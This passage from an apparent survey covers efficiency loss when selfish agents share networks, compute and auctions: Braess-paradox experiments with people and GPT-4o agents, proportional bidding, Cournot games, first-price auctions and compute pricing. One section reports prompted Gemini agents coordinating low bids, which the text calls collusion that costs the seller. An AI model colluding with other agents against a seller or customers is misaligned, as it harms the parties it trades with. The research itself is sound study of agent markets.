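*Choice of routes in congested traffic networks* (Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues, 2009) found that people fell into the trap even after repeated play. Students were paid to play the 18-agent game. Three groups played 40 rounds without the bridge and then 40 with it, and three groups did the reverse. After each round, players learned how many people had taken each route. Without the bridge, they split almost evenly. With it, an average of 14.8 of the 18 crossed, and by the last round everyone did. The order of the two networks made no difference.

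Aoki and colleagues repeated the experiment with 144 students in Japan, who played 40 rounds without the bridge, 40 with it and 40 more without it. Each player received 400 points per round and paid the travel cost out of them. In the control groups, average earnings fell from 95.5 points to 46.5 when the bridge opened and rose to 96.3 when it closed. All 144 players earned less while it was open.

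Before trying the bridge, 83 of the 144 players said they preferred the network with it. After 40 rounds, only ten did. Players therefore recognised the problem from experience, but they kept using the bridge while it was open because no one could gain by staying off it alone. To gain, they would have had to close it as a group. Players who had both voted for the bridge and offered to pay for it were slightly more reluctant to give it up, but only six of the 36 in that condition still wanted it.

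The effect also appears on a more complex network. Gisches and Rapoport (2010), in *Degrading network capacity may improve performance*, gave ten groups of 18 students a network with four routes and two optional links. Adding the links raises the equilibrium cost from 190 to 240 because everyone switches to two new routes. Some players used the old routes in the first few rounds, but over 60 rounds they moved steadily towards the new ones.

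An added link can also disrupt successful coordination. In *The Braess Paradox and Coordination Failure in Directed Networks with Mixed Externalities*, people used a network where some links became congested and others became cheaper as more people shared them. In nine of ten sessions on the original network, they coordinated on the equilibrium with the highest welfare. After the researchers added a link, many switched to a new route, and individual costs rose by 37% on average.

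### Language models on the bridge

*The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* reports the same two 18-agent games with copies of GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024. Each copy's goal was to minimise its own cost over 40 rounds. The experiments varied how the history of play was presented. Each agent saw either the full chat, including its own earlier reasoning, or a short summary of past rounds. It also saw either its payoff in each round or its regret, and either everyone's choice of route or only its own.

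An agent's "regret" in a round is how much it would have saved by taking the best route, given what everyone else did. The table shows how many of the 18 agents crossed the bridge on average.

| What each agent saw | Full chat | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs, everyone's routes | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Payoffs, own route only | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| Regret, everyone's routes | 9.9 | 17.4 |
| Regret, own route only | 17.5 | 17.7 |

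Two standard learning algorithms, multiplicative weights and EXP3, averaged 13.9 and 13.8. Changing how the history was presented moved GPT-4o from far below the human average of 14.8 to well above it. Reporting regret almost reveals which route is best for an agent, because its regret is always zero on the bridge and at least 30 on the other routes.

A low count on the bridge did not mean the agents were showing restraint. On the network without the bridge, agents with the full chat tended to crowd onto one route. The emptier route carried only about 15% of them on average, compared with about 40% for agents with summaries and 50% at equilibrium. One agent expected drivers to leave a crowded route for the other, then made the same switch itself. The full chat also led agents to give too much weight to the most recent round.

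Summaries raised agents' earnings on the network without the bridge, where the equilibrium is optimal, and generally lowered them on the network with it. This suggests that better agents may not solve the problem, because an agent that gets better at reducing its own cost will cross the bridge more reliably. If all 18 improve in this way, each incurs a cost of 360. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4o and should easily see that crossing the bridge always lowers their own cost. The experiment did not test whether they would also recognise the shared interest in staying off it and trust the other agents to do so.

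Learning agents can avoid the paradox if they share a goal. *A Multi-Agent, Policy-Gradient approach to Network Routing* (Tao, Baxter and Weaver, 2025) describes an experiment from around 2001 on a similar network, where six packets per time step take 83 units of time each without an added link and 92 at the selfish equilibrium with it. The agents were routers that adjusted their routing probabilities by trial and error. They did not communicate, but all received the same reward, based on the travel times of all the packets. In a typical run they learned to send half the packets down each old route and none over the new link. This shows that independent learning is not enough to cause the paradox, but the result doesn't apply to agents that work for competing users, because these routers were not selfish.

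### Telling agents about a route

Information alone can set off the paradox, because a link does no harm while nobody knows about it. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and Malekian studied this in 2018 as the "informational Braess' paradox", in which users who learn about additional routes end up worse off.

The 18-agent network shows how this can happen. Suppose the bridge has always been open but only k agents know about it. All k use it, and the rest split evenly between the old routes. Each informed agent pays 180 + 10k, and each uninformed agent pays 300 + 5k. With two informed agents, those two pay 200 each and the others pay 310. With 12, the informed agents pay 300, the same as when nobody knew about the bridge, and the other six pay 360. With 14, even the informed agents pay 320, which is more than they paid at the start.

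At every stage, an uninformed agent would save at least 30 by learning about the bridge. A service selling route information would therefore always have willing customers, although only the first few would benefit much. Agents that search for routes on their own would spread the knowledge without such a service.

Information about current conditions can have a similar effect. In *An experimental study of the Online Information Paradox*, 12 groups of 12 people chose routes in a laboratory game, on a network where theory predicted that receiving information during the journey would raise total travel cost. The predicted increase was statistically significant in 11 of the 12 groups.

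Gisches and Rapoport compared two levels of feedback on their larger network. Five groups learned everyone's routes and payoffs after each round, while players in the other five learned only how many people had shared their own route. With the harmful links in place, the less informed players earned 11.3% more, averaging 62.9 points per round against 56.6. The equilibrium payoff was 50. The less informed players were slower to abandon the old routes, and by the last ten rounds their advantage had shrunk to one point. But slower learning can't fully explain the advantage, because they also earned 2.8% more on the network without the links, where the equilibrium was the best possible outcome.

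GPT-4o agents, by contrast, crossed the bridge more often when they saw only their own routes than when they saw everyone's. Withholding information about other agents therefore does not reliably keep agents out of a bad equilibrium and may help them reach it.

### Forgetting a server

Memory determines which options an agent considers, so improving memory can do the same harm as adding a link. *Endogenous Information in Routing Games* (Alqithami, 2026) illustrates this with the first two-server example, where agents that remember both servers all use the fast one and wait one second.

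Suppose half the agents have forgotten the fast server. They wait one second on the slow server while the others wait half a second on the fast one, so the average wait falls to 3/4 of a second, the same as under a planner. If every agent remembered the fast server again, the average would return to one second with no change in the hardware. Alqithami proves that on any network with at least two routes between one origin and one destination, remembering more routes harms agents for some delay functions.

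That covers even parallel servers, which are immune to Braess's original paradox. The results differ because Alqithami measures total delay. The agents that regain their memory wait one second both before and after, but the wait for agents that had remembered all along doubles from half a second to one second.

Developers already decide how much history an AI agent keeps, so they could in principle use forgetting to control congestion. Alqithami models agents with a short list of remembered routes that drop the least recently used one when the list is full. If the list holds only one route, the model is equivalent to one in which agents favour routes in proportion to how often an interface shows them, so recommendations could steer traffic. But an agent that has forgotten the faster server waits twice as long as one that remembers it, so its owner has good reason to restore its memory. Alqithami's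 experiments are simulations and use no data from real travellers or deployed AI agents.

### Watching other agents

Agents can also learn from one another's past choices. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) tested how this affects ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight language model. In each of the 20 rounds of their congestion game, every agent chose whether to go to a bar or stay home. Staying home was worth 1. Going was worth 10 if at most six agents went, and −2 otherwise. Agents deciding whether to try for one of six execution slots would face much the same problem.

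Every agent knew its own history and the previous round's total attendance. The researchers then added between 0 and 90 observation links, each of which let one agent see another's past choices. With 90 links, every agent could see all the others. The researchers did 12 runs for each number of links. Welfare was the sum of all the agents' payoffs over the 20 rounds, with each round counting 5% less than the one before, and no payments to a seller.

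Average welfare was 192 with no links, 196 with 25, 154 with 70 and 125 with all 90. If exactly six agents had gone to the bar every time, welfare would have been about 821, so the efficiency ratio was 23% without links and 15% with all of them. The fully informed agents did slightly worse than if nobody had ever gone, which would have given a welfare of 128.

Ilami and Heydari suggest that seeing others' choices correlates agents' behaviour, so that too many or too few go to the bar at once. The logs partly support this. In the other five games they studied, agents tended to copy the agents they could see, but in the bar game they tended to do the opposite. If many agents avoid the same crowd, they may leave the bar half empty in the next round, much like the learning agents that swing between two servers. Shared request counts can synchronise agents on a server pool in the same way.

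Welfare also depended on how the links were arranged. With 40 links, it was 163 when a few well-connected agents linked the group and 110 when the agents formed two tight clusters with little contact between them.

More information helped in games where the agents' interests were better aligned. In one, an agent that tried an unknown option could reveal its value to any agent watching, and welfare rose from 1,823 with no links to 2,031 with all 90. But in a game where agents could contribute to a common pool or keep their money, welfare fell from 9,299 to 5,514, as agents copied one another's low contributions.

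The drop in the bar game may be larger or smaller in other systems. Ilami and Heydari tested one small model and one congestion game, and they chose the bar's capacity and the wording of the prompt after pilot runs so that information could affect the outcome. The prompt also told agents that going to the bar was usually the better choice, which may have encouraged overcrowding at every level of information.

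## How much is lost when agents bid for shares of bandwidth or compute?

So far, agents have given up only time to use shared capacity. An operator that charges money can direct capacity to the agents that value it most, but an agent that knows its own bid raises the price will bid less. Under the simplest way of selling shares, this underbidding loses at most a quarter of the possible welfare.

### Paying for a share

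The mathematician Frank Kelly proposed the proportional mechanism for communication networks in 1997. Each agent chooses how much to pay, and the operator divides the capacity in proportion to the payments. If agents pay $6, $3 and $1 for a link that carries 100 megabits per second, they receive 60, 30 and 10 megabits per second. Each pays 10 cents per megabit per second, which is the total payment divided by the capacity. According to *On the Efficiency of the Proportional Allocation Mechanism for Divisible Resources* (2015), several distributed computing systems have allocated resources this way.

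Let U(d) be the value, in money, that an agent gets from d units of capacity. Each extra unit is worth no more than the one before, so U is concave. Social welfare is the sum of these values over all agents. Payments cancel out because the operator receives what the agents pay.

*Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game* (Johari and Tsitsiklis, 2004) sets out Kelly's argument that the mechanism is efficient when agents take the price as given. All agents face the same price, μ per unit, and each buys until one more unit would be worth exactly μ to it. An extra unit is therefore worth μ to every agent that buys and at most μ to any agent that doesn't, so moving capacity from one agent to another can't increase the total value. The operator achieves the optimum without knowing what capacity is worth to any agent.

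### When agents anticipate the price

An agent with a large share moves the price noticeably. If it bids w, the others bid W in total and the capacity is C, the agent receives d = C·w/(w + W) units. The price μ is (w + W)/C, so a small extra payment buys capacity at the rate of

(1/μ)·(1 − d/C)

units per dollar. A price-taking agent would expect 1/μ. The agent stops raising its bid when the last dollar buys exactly a dollar's worth of capacity, which gives the equilibrium condition

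U′(d)·(1 − d/C) = μ

where U′(d) is the value of one more unit. An agent with 1% of the capacity behaves almost like a price taker. An agent with half of it stops buying while another unit is still worth twice the price. Johari and Tsitsiklis credit Hajek and Gopalakrishnan with the proof that there is exactly one Nash equilibrium when at least two agents share a link.

In the worst case, one large agent and very many small agents compete for one unit of capacity, which the large agent values at $1 and the small agents value at about 50 cents. Welfare is highest, at $1, when the large agent gets all of it. At equilibrium the price is 50 cents and the large agent buys only half, since 1·(1 − 1/2) = 1/2. The small agents share the other half, so welfare is 1/2 + (1/2)·(1/2) = 3/4.

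*Welfare guarantees for proportional allocations* (Caragiannis and Voudouris, 2014) gives the exact figures for any number of small agents. With ten small agents, each values capacity at about 53 cents per unit and bids 2.5 cents, while the large agent bids 25 cents. Welfare is 76% of the optimum. Doubling its bid would raise the large agent's share only from 1/2 to 2/3, so it would pay 25 cents more for extra capacity worth 17 cents.

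### Why the loss stops at a quarter

In their proof, Johari and Tsitsiklis first reduce the problem to agents whose value is linear in their share. They replace each agent's value curve with its tangent at the equilibrium. The equilibrium condition depends only on the slope, so nobody's share changes. A tangent never lies below a concave curve, so optimal welfare can only rise. They then shift each tangent down until it passes through zero. This subtracts the same amount from welfare at the equilibrium and at the optimum, which can only lower the ratio of equilibrium welfare to optimal welfare.

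Now choose units so that the capacity and the steepest slope are both 1. The optimum is then 1. If the agent with the steepest slope has a share d at equilibrium, the price must be 1 − d. Every other agent that buys anything values a unit at no less than the price, so welfare is at least

d + (1 − d)·(1 − d) = 1 − d(1 − d)

The loss d(1 − d) is largest at d = 1/2, where it is 1/4.

An operator can use this formula to bound the loss at a particular equilibrium as well as in the worst case. The agent with the steepest slope also has the largest share, which the operator can read from its own records. The loss is at most 4.75% if no agent has more than 5% of the capacity, and at most 9% if one agent has 90%.

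An efficiency ratio of 3/4 corresponds to a price of anarchy of 4/3, the same as for selfish routing with affine delays. Johari and Tsitsiklis noticed the match but left open whether the two games were related. *The price of anarchy of the proportional allocation mechanism revisited* (Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses, 2013) later connected them. The bidding bound holds for all concave valuations, but the routing bound fails for steeper delays.

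### Networks of links

The 3/4 guarantee also holds on a network if agents bid separately for each link, even if they can choose among several routes. Johari and Tsitsiklis extend it to agents that need several resources at once, which could be processor time, memory and bandwidth, as long as each agent's value is a concave function of its whole bundle.

The rules need one change, because a link that can't fill up has no stable price. Suppose every agent needs both a small link and a large one. Some agent always has more of the large link than it can use, so it gains by bidding less there. The bids keep falling, but if they all reach zero, nobody receives any capacity and an agent gains by bidding again. Johari and Tsitsiklis restore an equilibrium by letting agents request capacity at no charge on a link where nobody bids.

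Bidding separately on each link is also a burden, since an agent has to know every link it might use and its price. In Kelly's original design, agents submitted one bid per path. *A Scalable Network Resource Allocation Mechanism With Bounded Efficiency Loss* (Johari and Tsitsiklis, 2006) cites a proof by Hajek and Yang that the loss can be arbitrarily high under that design.

### Agents that are still learning

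For no-regret agents, the proven guarantee falls from 3/4 to 1/2. Caragiannis and Voudouris compare each agent's payoff with what it would have earned from one fixed bid, equal to its share at the optimum times the average total of the others' bids. This bid would have earned at least half of the agent's value at the optimum, minus the bid itself. Summed over all agents, payoffs are therefore at least half the optimal welfare minus total payments. Welfare includes those payments as the operator's gain, so it is at least half the optimum. The same bound covers agents that know only the probability distribution of the others' values.

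Learning agents may well do better than this. Ben Mazziane, Mboulou Moutoubi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Proportional Allocation Auctions Games*, study agents whose value grows with the logarithm of their share, as it can for companies renting slices of a wireless network. They prove that bids converge to the Nash equilibrium if all agents adjust by small steps in the direction that would have raised their payoff. Bids also converge if all agents make the best reply to the previous round, provided the minimum bid is high enough. In simulations with 2 to 20 agents, best replies settled within 15 rounds, while small steps of a fixed size took 117 to 252. When agents used different rules, bids could fail to settle, but average payoffs stayed close to those at equilibrium.

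### Budgets and price-setting sellers

The 3/4 guarantee assumes that agents can pay what capacity is worth to them. Suppose one agent values the whole capacity at $100 but has only 1 cent to spend, and another values it at $1 and has no budget limit. The first bids its cent. The second's best reply is 9 cents, so the first gets a tenth of the capacity. Welfare is $10.90 out of a possible $100, and the ratio would be even lower if the first agent had a smaller budget.

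Researchers often respond by measuring welfare with each agent's value capped at its budget, which is called effective or liquid welfare. By this measure, Caragiannis and Voudouris prove a guarantee of 36% of the maximum, and *On the Efficiency of the Proportional Allocation Mechanism for Divisible Resources* improves this to 38%. The example above scores about 90%, even though the agent with the valuable job gets little capacity. This measure is reasonable for judging how well a mechanism does with the money agents have, but it hides the harm to poor users.

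Other rules for dividing capacity can lose less welfare than Kelly's rule when budgets don't limit the agents. *The efficiency of resource allocation mechanisms for budget-constrained users* (2017) describes one by Sanghavi and Hajek with a price of anarchy of 8/7 for two agents, the lowest possible when agents pay their bids. This advantage does not hold when budgets limit the agents.

The guarantee also assumes that the operator sells all its capacity. A single seller that sets its own price may prefer to hold some back. Suppose a thousand users each want one slot on a server pool with a thousand free slots. The first values a slot at $1, the second at $1/2, the third at $1/3, and so on. If the seller charges $1/k, k users buy, so revenue is $1 for every k. The seller therefore loses no revenue by selling only one slot, at $1, but welfare is then $1 instead of the $7.49 from filling the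 pool.

### Choosing quantities instead of payments

In a Cournot game, each agent chooses a quantity and the price depends on the total. If the agents are buyers, the price is the marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. Welfare is the agents' total value minus the cost of supply, and payments again cancel out.

Johari and Tsitsiklis (2005) prove in *Efficiency Loss in Cournot Games* that if marginal cost is affine and agents' values are concave, welfare at equilibrium is at least 2/3 of the maximum. The worst case again has one large agent and many small ones. Let the marginal cost equal the total quantity q, so that supplying q costs q²/2, and let the large agent value each unit at 1. Welfare is highest when the large agent buys one unit, which gives 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

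If many small agents that value a unit at about 2/3 join, the total quantity and the price at equilibrium are both 2/3. The large agent buys only 1/3, because one more unit would be worth 1 to it and would also cost it 1. It would pay 2/3 for the unit itself and 1/3 more for what it already buys, since the price would rise. The small agents buy the other 1/3. Total value is 1/3 + 2/9 and supply costs 2/9, so welfare is 1/3, which is 2/3 of the optimum.

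The same bound applies to sellers who have convex costs and face an affine demand curve. The loss is at most 1/(2N + 1), or about 5% for ten agents, if the N agents are identical, the price curve is smooth, and there is only one equilibrium. With a single seller who has convex costs, the loss is at most a third if the demand curve is concave, which it isn't for the thousand users above.

If the price is not affine, almost all welfare can be lost. Suppose a server pool costs 10 cents per unit for the first unit of capacity, and beyond that the marginal cost rises by $100 per additional unit. One agent values capacity at $1 per unit and another at 10 cents. At one equilibrium, the second agent takes 99.1% of the cheap capacity and the first takes 0.9%, so welfare is less than 1% of the maximum. The first agent would gain from more capacity, but buying more would push the price up steeply. An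 operator that rents expensive outside servers when its own are full has costs of roughly this shape.

Where marginal costs are affine, choosing quantities does have an advantage on networks, because agents need to know only the price of each path. Johari and Tsitsiklis (2006) show that the bound of 2/3, though weaker than 3/4, holds when each agent chooses how much to send along each path and pays the sum of the link prices.

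### Gemini agents in both games

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had copies of Google's Gemini Pro model play the proportional and Cournot games. Each copy ran in a separate session and could communicate with the others only through its choices.

The results depended heavily on the prompt. Agents prompted to maximise only their current-round payoff made best replies and converged to the Nash equilibrium. Agents prompted to maximise their total payoff over many rounds recognised that the game was repeated but changed their actions very slowly. When the prompt left out the number of rounds, agents switched unstably between short-term and long-term play.

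Another prompt for the proportional game included the fact that if all agents cut their bids by the same factor, they would keep the same shares and pay less. With this prompt, two agents that each valued the capacity at 2 moved away from the Nash equilibrium, where both bid 0.5 and earn 0.5. In one run, an agent cut its bid to 0.1 while the other bid 0.2. The first agent earned 0.57 and decided to hold its bid, reasoning that if the other agent matched its bid, both would earn 0.9. Over repeated runs, the agents settled on low bids.

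These low bids are not a Nash equilibrium of a single round, because if one agent bids 0.1, the other can earn about 1.21 by bidding 0.35. The prompt also addressed this incentive by instructing agents to aim for low bids, signal that aim by bidding low, and punish an opponent that exploited them. The experiment therefore shows that Gemini can carry out such a strategy, but it is weak evidence that Gemini would find one unprompted.

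In the Cournot game, two agents that valued each unit at 15 started at the Nash equilibrium of 5 units each. One cut its purchase to 4 and then to 3.75, and the other followed. By round five both were buying 3.75, the quantity that maximises their joint payoff. When the researchers made one agent buy 5.625, the other went back to 5, then returned to 3.75 after the first cut its purchase to 2.5. The agents showed less restraint as the last round approached, after which no agent could punish another.

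### Cooperation or collusion?

Yao and colleagues define "social welfare" as the sum of the agents' payoffs after payment, which leaves out the seller. By that measure, they describe the low bids as cooperation that reaches the social optimum. The table adds the seller's surplus, which is revenue minus the cost of supply. It treats capacity in the proportional game as free to supply and the price in the Cournot game as the marginal cost, as Johari and Tsitsiklis do.

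| Game and outcome | Agents' payoffs | Seller's surplus | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional, both bid 0.5 (Nash) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Proportional, both bid 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Cournot, both buy 5 (Nash) | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Cournot, both buy 3.75 | 56.3 | 28.1 | 84.4 |

In the proportional game, the lower bids only transfer money from the seller to the agents. The Nash equilibrium was already efficient because both agents valued capacity equally, so any division of it was worth 2. Cutting every bid by the same factor leaves the agents' shares unchanged, so it would not improve an inefficient allocation either. In the worst case for the 3/4 bound, the large agent would still have half the capacity and welfare would still be 3/4.

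In the Cournot game, coordination lowers the efficiency ratio from 89% at the Nash equilibrium to 75%, where the maximum welfare is 112.5. The agents gain 6.3, but the seller loses 21.9. Tsitsiklis and Xu (2017), in *Profit loss in Cournot oligopolies*, use the same benchmark of maximum joint payoff for competing sellers, and describe it as what the sellers would get if they colluded.

"Collusion" is therefore the better word for both games when an independent seller owns the resource, as it is when pricing agents keep prices high at their customers' expense. It fits less well when the bids are internal credits on a company's own cluster, because the operator has no use for the revenue. Even there, low bids would make the price a poor guide to when more capacity is needed. In the table, the price falls by 80% although the agents value the capacity as much as before.

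Whether agents collude may depend on what they can observe. With more than two agents, Yao and colleagues found that coordination developed when each agent saw every other agent's action, but not when it saw only the total. An agent needs only the total to calculate its payoff, but can't tell from it who has cut a bid and who should be punished. An operator could therefore publish the price and keep individual bids private. But agents that saw only the total acted somewhat erratically in the experiment, so an operator could not assume that they would return to the Nash equilibrium.

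## How much is lost when AI agents compete in auctions and markets?

Proportional sharing works for capacity that an operator can divide, but a single job or advertising slot has to go to one agent, and sellers often choose that agent by auction. In a first-price auction, each agent submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays what it bid. Social welfare is the sum of the agents' payoffs and the seller's revenue. The payment cancels out, so welfare equals the winner's value. The efficiency ratio is the winner's value divided by the highest value among the bidders.

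### How the wrong bidder wins

An agent gains nothing by winning at a price equal to its full value, so it bids less. Economists call this shading, and it does no harm if everyone shades to the same degree. Jin and Lu (2022), in *First Price Auction is 1 − 1/e² Efficient*, recount a 1961 example by the economist William Vickrey. Two bidders each have a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $1. At equilibrium each bids half its value, so the one with the higher value always wins.

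Welfare falls when agents have reason to shade their bids by different amounts. In another of Jin and Lu's examples, agent A always values the item at $1, while agent B's value is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $1. Agent A could bid 75 cents and always win, keeping 25 cents, or bid 50 cents and win half the time, keeping 50 cents when it wins. Both bids earn it 25 cents on average. At equilibrium, A picks a bid at random between 50 and 75 cents. When B's value is 75 cents, B bids 67 cents and wins 55% of the time, although A values the item more.

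Averaged over all of B's possible values, B wins a quarter of the auctions. The efficiency ratio is still about 96%, because most of B's wins happen when its value is close to A's.

### A guarantee of 63%

A first-price auction achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the maximum welfare at equilibrium, however lopsided the bidders' values are. *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms* (Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2012) gives a short proof that considers one deviation from equilibrium bidding.

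Let v be the highest value, p the highest bid by any rival of the agent with that value, and R the winning bid. Suppose that agent replaced its bid with a random one between 0 and (1 − 1/e)v, choosing a bid of x with probability density 1/(v − x). The upper limit is the point at which these probabilities add up to 1. A winning bid of x leaves the agent with v − x, which exactly cancels the density. Its expected payoff is therefore at least

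∫ (v − x) · 1/(v − x) dx = (1 − 1/e)v − p

where the integral runs from p to (1 − 1/e)v. For example, an agent with a value of $1 would bid up to 63 cents, and if the best rival bid were 40 cents, it would earn 23 cents on average.

At equilibrium no agent gains by switching, so the agents' payoffs add up to at least (1 − 1/e)v − p. Since p is at most the seller's revenue, R, this sum is at least (1 − 1/e)v − R. Welfare is the agents' payoffs plus R, so it is at least (1 − 1/e)v.

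An agent doesn't need to know that its value is the highest, because any agent could follow the same recipe with its own value without risking a loss. So the guarantee covers agents that know only their own values, and *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (2016) notes that it holds even when those values are correlated. Because the argument is a smoothness proof, the 63% guarantee also applies to no-regret agents that never reach an equilibrium.

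Syrgkanis and Tardos designed their method for markets in which different sellers run many auctions without coordinating. If the auctions take place at once, the guarantee stays at 63%, provided the items don't complement one another. The guarantee doesn't cover an agent that needs a processor from one seller and memory from another and has no use for either alone. If the auctions take place one after another and each agent needs only one item, the guarantee halves to about 32%.

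Other auction formats have weaker guarantees. In an all-pay auction the losers also pay their bids, much as when several agents use compute on a task and only the best answer earns a reward. The guarantee is 50%, but it assumes that someone receives every bid as money, so any compute the losers waste would be a further loss. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, there is no guarantee unless agents avoid bidding above their values. Suppose one agent values an item at $1 and bids nothing, while another values it at 1 cent and bids $2. The second agent wins for free, and the first would have to pay $2 to outbid it, so neither gains by changing its bid and welfare stays at 1% of the maximum.

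### When values are independent

Jin and Lu proved that the guarantee for a single first-price auction rises to 1 − 1/e², or about 86.5%, if the agents' values are statistically independent. Earlier work had placed the exact figure between 74.3% and 86.9%. Jin and Lu started from an arbitrary auction and modified it step by step, never improving its efficiency ratio, until they reached the worst case. This method does not use smoothness.

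That case has one agent with a fixed value of 1 and many weaker agents whose values never exceed about 0.73. Each weaker agent almost never wins, but together they win often enough to cause the loss. The worst case for proportional sharing had a similar structure, with one large buyer and many small ones.

Choosing a better equilibrium would not improve the guarantee. *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* (2026) notes that researchers now know the exact price of stability as well as the price of anarchy, and a later proof by Jin and Lu shows that the two are equal for independent values.

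### Agents that bid for prompts

In *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026), Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research apply these bounds to AI agents that compete to answer users' prompts. The agent with the highest bid pays the platform, answers the prompt and collects a reward that depends on the quality of its answer. An agent's value for a prompt is the reward it expects minus the cost of answering.

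Recent proposals for such markets mostly use second-price auctions, in which bidding one's true value is the best strategy. But the winner has to trust the platform to report the second-highest bid honestly. In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, which is simpler and more transparent. However, a first-price auction can lose up to 37% of welfare, or up to 13.5% when bidders' values are independent. Trivedi and colleagues argue that the loss should usually be much smaller when the agents are language models.

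Their main reason is that several models can often do the same job almost equally well. Let M be the average, over all prompts, of the highest value that any agent has. Suppose at least two agents always value the prompt at αM or more. Then the winning bid can never be lower than αM. If it were, either of the two could win by bidding slightly more, and since they cannot both be winning already, at least one of them would gain by doing so. Welfare is therefore at least αM. The deviation from the 63% proof, applied only to the value above this floor, recovers at least 1 − 1/e of the rest. Together these give

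efficiency ratio ≥ (1 − 1/e) + α/e

The guarantee rises from 63% to 82% if a second agent always values the prompt at half of M or more, and to 100% if α is 1.

No real market would meet this condition on every prompt, since an unusual question may suit only one model. Trivedi and colleagues therefore also consider a floor that fails on a fraction ε of prompts, with m agents instead of two. The guarantee becomes

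(1 − 1/e) + α · max(0, 1/e − S), where S = [εᵐ⁻¹ · (m − (m − 1)ε)]^(1/m)

The penalty S shrinks as more agents reach the floor. If m agents reach 90% of M on 90% of prompts, the guarantee is 74% for m = 4 and 84% for m = 16. It stays at 63% for m = 2, because a floor with two agents improves the guarantee only if it holds on more than 93% of prompts. An operator therefore needs several comparable models, not just a reliable second-best one.

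Independence could also help. Trivedi and colleagues prove that the 86.5% guarantee holds approximately when models' values are nearly independent given the prompt. Different models' values are correlated, because hard prompts are hard for most models, but much of this correlation may disappear once everyone has seen the prompt. In the data they used, the prompt alone predicted 67% of the variation in a model's value, and adding a rival's value explained only another 5%. As they acknowledge, these statistics don't establish that real values are close enough to independent for the guarantee to be useful.

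### A market of 110 models

Trivedi and colleagues simulated auctions to measure the loss in practice, using EmbedLLM, a dataset of scored answers from 112 language models to more than 30,000 prompts. They left out two models of unknown size. A model's value for a prompt was its estimated chance of answering correctly, minus a cost proportional to its size. Each bidder had its own value and the prompt's category, one of 20 broad groups, but only a statistical distribution of its rivals' values.

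At a typical equilibrium, the auction achieved 99.2% of the maximum welfare. In a search for a bad equilibrium, each bidder chose the bid that reduced welfare most while keeping at least 95% of the payoff it could have earned. Welfare was still 98.8% of the maximum. The guaranteed minimum calculated for this market was 79.9%, well below both results.

For comparison, sending every prompt to the best single model achieved 78.1%, and choosing the best model for each of the 20 groups achieved 89.4%. The auction had an advantage because each bidder knew its own value for the individual prompt, while the router knew only the group. On each method's worst group, the auction reached 96.0% at the typical equilibrium and routing by group reached 64.0%.

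Welfare loss depended more on competition than on the quality of the best model. Trivedi and colleagues compared groups of four models that had nearly the same optimal welfare. With four similar chat models, the winner bid 12% below its value and the welfare loss at the adversarial equilibrium was 0.4%. With one strong general model and three weaker ones, the winner bid 29% below its value and the loss was 5.1%. Replacing one of the weaker models with a second general one cut the loss to 0.8%.

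The bidders were simulated. A solver calculated their bids from stored scores, and no language model chose a bid. Each bidder was also given exact knowledge of its own value, which is an optimistic assumption. A deployed agent that overestimates its chance of answering correctly will bid too much and win prompts that others would have answered better, even if the equilibrium is efficient. Trivedi and colleagues also point out that agents still learning to bid could do considerably worse than any equilibrium, or better.

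### When the platform bids too

A platform can create a floor itself by entering its own model. It announces what its model's answer to each prompt would be worth and commits to bidding exactly that amount. Other agents then can't win with a lower bid, so they have less room to shade, and any prompt that no one outbids the platform for still gets an answer of the announced value. If the platform's model is worth a share r of M on average, the guarantee is

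(1 − 1/e) + r/e

This guarantee has the same form as the earlier one, but its condition is much easier to meet because r is an average over all prompts, while α had to hold for every prompt. A platform whose model's answers are worth 80% as much as the best available answers on average can guarantee 93% of the maximum welfare, even if the model is poor at some tasks.

In the simulations, a platform model made little difference to average welfare, which was already about 98%, but it did help in the worst cases. With five rivals drawn at random alongside the strongest model, 99.9% of markets achieved at least 94% welfare at an adversarial equilibrium. A platform model in the top half of the ranking raised that 94% to 96%.

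The guarantee relies on the platform bidding honestly. If the platform bid strategically to favour its own model, it would be another selfish agent, and it could see everyone else's bids.

Excluding weak models before the auction can also strengthen competition, but a filter that is too strict removes models that would have been best on some prompts. When the simulated platform admitted only the leading model for each group of prompts, average welfare fell from about 99% to 91%.

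### Paying for compute

Most users of hosted language models choose a provider without holding an auction and pay for the tokens its model generates, including reasoning they never see. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows that this arrangement rewards providers for using too much test-time compute, the extra computation a model does while answering.

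In their example, two providers can each run a model in low-compute or high-compute mode, and both charge 25% more than their costs. A user values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents. The table shows the results per query, where welfare is the user's gain plus the provider's profit.

| Provider and mode | Accuracy | Cost | Price | User's gain | Profit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
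| Provider 1, low | 70% | $0.25 | $0.31 | $1.09 | $0.06 | $1.15 |
| Provider 1, high | 90% | $1.00 | $1.25 | $0.55 | $0.25 | $0.80 |
| Provider 2, low | 50% | $0.50 | $0.63 | $0.38 | $0.13 | $0.50 |
| Provider 2, high | 95% | $10.00 | $12.50 | −$10.60 | $2.50 | −$8.10 |

The user prefers provider 1 in either mode, so provider 1 picks the high mode, which is four times as profitable. The extra 20 points of accuracy are worth 40 cents to the user but cost 75 cents to produce. Welfare is 80 cents instead of $1.15, an efficiency ratio of 70%.

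Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally when users always choose the best offer. The provider that can offer the most value wins every user, then increases its compute as far as it can while still beating the best offer any rival could make. A close rival limits the waste, much as a second strong bidder limits bid shading in an auction.

Researchers estimated the loss by simulating providers that answered school mathematics questions. With nine Llama and Qwen models that could generate up to 64 answers and submit the best, the price of anarchy was 1.19, so the market lost 16% of the possible welfare. With three reasoning models, the loss was about 0.6%.

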